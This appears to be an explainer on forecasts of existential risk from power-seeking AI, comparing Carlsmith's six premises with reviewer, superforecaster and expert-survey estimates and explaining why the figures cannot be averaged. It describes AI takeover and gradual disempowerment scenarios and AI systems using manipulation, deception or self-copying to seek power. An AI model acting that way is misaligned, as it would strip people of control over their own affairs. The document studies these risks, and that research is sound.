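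*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people as "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote, and argues that their lives would lose any coherent meaning. That seems too strong, since monks who take a vow of obedience let others make many of their decisions, and plenty of them find their lives deeply meaningful. But a monk can leave the monastery, whereas people who had handed their work and government to AI might be unable to take power back, because they would have given up the means to do so.

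A slow loss of power could therefore be much less bad than a takeover, or just as bad. If people were comfortable, understood what they had given up and could take it back, they would hardly have lost power at all. If they were comfortable but could not take it back, they would have lost self-government but not their welfare, at least as long as the systems in charge kept providing for them. If they could no longer afford food, the loss could be as bad as a takeover, even if their grandparents had voted for every step.

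## Which steps do experts disagree about most?

Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's overall estimate is far too high or too low must disagree with at least one of his six premises. Separate estimates for each premise therefore show which ones people disagree about. Open Philanthropy collected these estimates from twelve reviewers of his report. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

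### The premises compared

Twenty-one superforecasters answered alone in September 2022. Other superforecasters then joined them on a shared platform to compare reasoning, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. The table gives each group's median answer, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
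|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% (10–90%) | 67.5% (5–91.5%) | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% (20–90%) | 85% (20–100%) | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 57.5% (0.1–80%) | 50% (5–100%) | 58% |
| Some seek power with a very large impact | 65% | 64% (10–95%) | 30% (0.001–100%) | 25% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 57% (0.5–95%) | 13.5% (0–70%) | 5% |
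| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% (50–98%) | 76.5% (0.1–100%) | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% (0.00002–65%) | 0.3% (0–15%) | 1% |

The reviewers' column leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and an anonymous computer scientist whose answers were unclear. Soares's overall estimate was more than 77%, and the computer scientist's was less than 0.001%.

These groups' medians for the alignment premise are almost identical, and both are higher than Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to all of the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Multiplying their 2023 answers to the first three premises by his answers to the last three gives about 10%, twice his own overall estimate. Multiplying his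 first three by their last three gives about 0.1%.

Reviewers and superforecasters disagree most about the fifth premise, that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity. The median reviewer thought this eleven times as likely as the superforecasters did in 2023, which alone changes the product of the estimates elevenfold.

The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves about the later premises. The middle half of their first answers ran from about 1% to 29% for the fifth premise and from 5% to 50% for the fourth, but only from about 39% to 70% for alignment. For the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, it ran from 20% to 98%. Among the ten reviewers, no premise stands out so clearly. Their wide range on alignment is due to Thorstad, who gave it 0.1%, while the next lowest answer was 15%.

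Some of these numbers don't fit together well. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Between the two rounds, the medians for the last three premises all fell, yet the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Some people may have counted routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. A group's medians also don't necessarily match the view of any one member.

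These forecasts are now out of date. The superforecasters gave their first answers before ChatGPT came out, and two of them put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 below 10%. Those two estimates are hard to defend since the breach of Hugging Face. The disagreement over the later premises is less out of date, because events have tested those premises less.

### Why the later premises divide people

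Much of the dispute over the fifth premise is about warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer known for his AI forecasts, gave the premise a 95% probability. He thought there were many ways people might never get a suitable warning, and he doubted they would respond well if they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave it 20%. He expected people to correct failures fairly easily, using cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems, unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time.

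The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who gave it 50%, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems. He also suggested that people might give AI systems power voluntarily, which is close to the gradual account.

Expertise in AI helps more with some premises than with others. AI researchers can test whether a training method makes a model more likely to seek power, but no experiment can show how governments would respond after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, and AI researchers may know little about governments. Superforecasters may know more about them, but they have no past cases of this kind to learn from.

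The sixth premise is much more a value judgment than a forecast. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human values. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to superforecasters about this premise because he regards it as largely a matter of philosophy. That seems right, since someone who predicts elections well may not be a good judge of which futures are worth having.

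Carlsmith said the results had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not change it much. He had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower estimates, the written arguments he had read had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

### What the newer surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

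The estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median was 10%. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first push governments to protect people. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree about much the same thing.

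The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Neither requires an AI that seeks power, so these figures are weak evidence about Carlsmith's fourth premise.

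*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is a larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It covers people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to almost 20,000 addresses, that about 10% of those invited replied, and that the answers were collected in December 2024. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal AI Impacts drew its list from.

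The main question in the 2023 survey was how likely AI progress was to lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because some people gave much higher answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

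This question doesn't distinguish between the ways AI could cause a disaster. One researcher might answer 10% because of viruses that terrorists design with AI, another because of an AI takeover, and a third because of gradual disempowerment. The survey therefore shows that many researchers are worried, but not which of Carlsmith's premises they accept.

### Does power-seeking AI rank above human concentration of power?

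Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, compared separate risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

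MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values among its 24 risks, and explains that this may lead an AI to use manipulation or deception to seek power. This risk was not in the top five for average severity. Concentration of power, in which AI gives a few people or organisations far more power and wealth than everyone else, came fourth.

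| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with no extra safeguards | With practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The gap of about one percentage point between concentration of power and AI pursuing its own goals is too small to mean much, because the study's 95% confidence interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The experts did expect safeguards to help slightly more against misaligned AI than against concentration of power. One of them called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to benefit from it.

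The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying, and covers harm from both misaligned systems and malicious people. Some of the worry about power-seeking AI is probably counted in the top row, so the study doesn't show that experts consider such AI a minor problem. It does give some support to LeCun's view that control of AI by a few people is also a serious danger.

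Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are. They disagreed more about misalignment and concentration of power than about risks such as cybercrime, which have past cases to learn from.

None of the three surveys reflects the breach of Hugging Face, because all of them had collected their answers before July 2026.

### Why the answers cannot be averaged

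The figure of 10% appears in two of these surveys, but it stands for different things.

| Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Assumption | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | AI progresses rapidly by 2030 | 10% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None | 10% |
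| Good Judgment's superforecasters | All six of Carlsmith's premises come true | 2070 | None | 1% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Loss of control of artificial general intelligence causes extinction or drastically reduces humanity's potential | 2200 | Such AI exists by 2070 | 6% |

If AI helped to start a war that killed a billion people and humanity then recovered, that would count under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not under AI Impacts'. The reverse could be true if people lived in comfort but permanently lost all their power to AI. Averaging the two answers would therefore not give the probability of either event.

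Experts can also agree about how dangerous slow and rapid progress would each be, yet give different overall estimates because they disagree about which is more likely. Suppose two experts accept the institute's figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If one thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate should be 3.6%. If the other thinks it has an 80% chance, hers should be 8.4%.

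Small changes in a question's wording can also change forecasts a great deal. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such effects and adds that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

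Selection can also raise estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question from the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about AI existential risk are probably more worried about it than most.

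Estimates from individuals are even harder to combine. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. The statement it cites gives no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure is lower, but Williams's overall estimate might be much lower than 70% if he expected governments to act.

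### Are these forecasts worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that capability is not the same as power, objected in September 2026 that forecasts of this kind are not based on special knowledge. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint to Scripps News that month, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

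A single estimate of the chance of extinction can't be checked against what happens. If someone gives it a 10% chance within ten years and everyone is still alive at the end, the estimate may have been sensible or absurd. But people can check some other forecasts by the same panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Accurate forecasts of this kind would be a reason to trust the panel about cybercrime, but only a weak reason to trust it about events that have never happened.

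The usual reply is that people still have to decide what to do. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI takeover is acting as if the risk were very small, even if it has never estimated it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, seems to accept both points. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he says of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He also says that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade does not seem unreasonable and that people should be cautious.

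Decisions often don't require precise estimates of these probabilities. A safeguard that costs $10 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth buying if that chance would otherwise be above 2%. Carlsmith's estimates imply a chance of about 14% that power-seeking AI does this much damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' medians imply about 10%. Both figures justify the safeguard, although Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ about tenfold on the chance that AI will go on to disempower humanity.

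The objection is much stronger against a policy that makes sense only at one end of the range. A policy with very large downsides might be justified if the chance of permanent disempowerment is 5% but not if it is 0.5%. No survey can settle which figure is right, so anyone who defends such a policy needs to defend the argument for the fifth premise, not just cite a median survey estimate.

### Who doubts each premise?

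The three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* offer a simpler way to sort these disputes. People differ about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and what opportunities their deployment will give them. Carlsmith's premises divide the same disputes more finely, and each has its doubters:

1. **APS systems are feasible:** the philosopher David Wallace gave this 10%, because he expected such systems to take much longer to arrive.
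2. **There are strong incentives to build them:** an anonymous software engineer gave this 50% and thought demand for machine learning might slow down.
3. **Aligned ones are much harder to build:** the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave this 15%, because it might be easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power.
4. **Some seek power with a very large impact:** the same software engineer gave this 10%, because earlier warnings would let people correct the problem.
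5. **This disempowers nearly all of humanity:** Thorstad gave this 0.5% because he doubts that the loss would be permanent, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stop capability from turning into power.
6. **That is an existential catastrophe:** Tarsney gave this 80%, because people might have been wrong to keep power from the AI systems in the first place.
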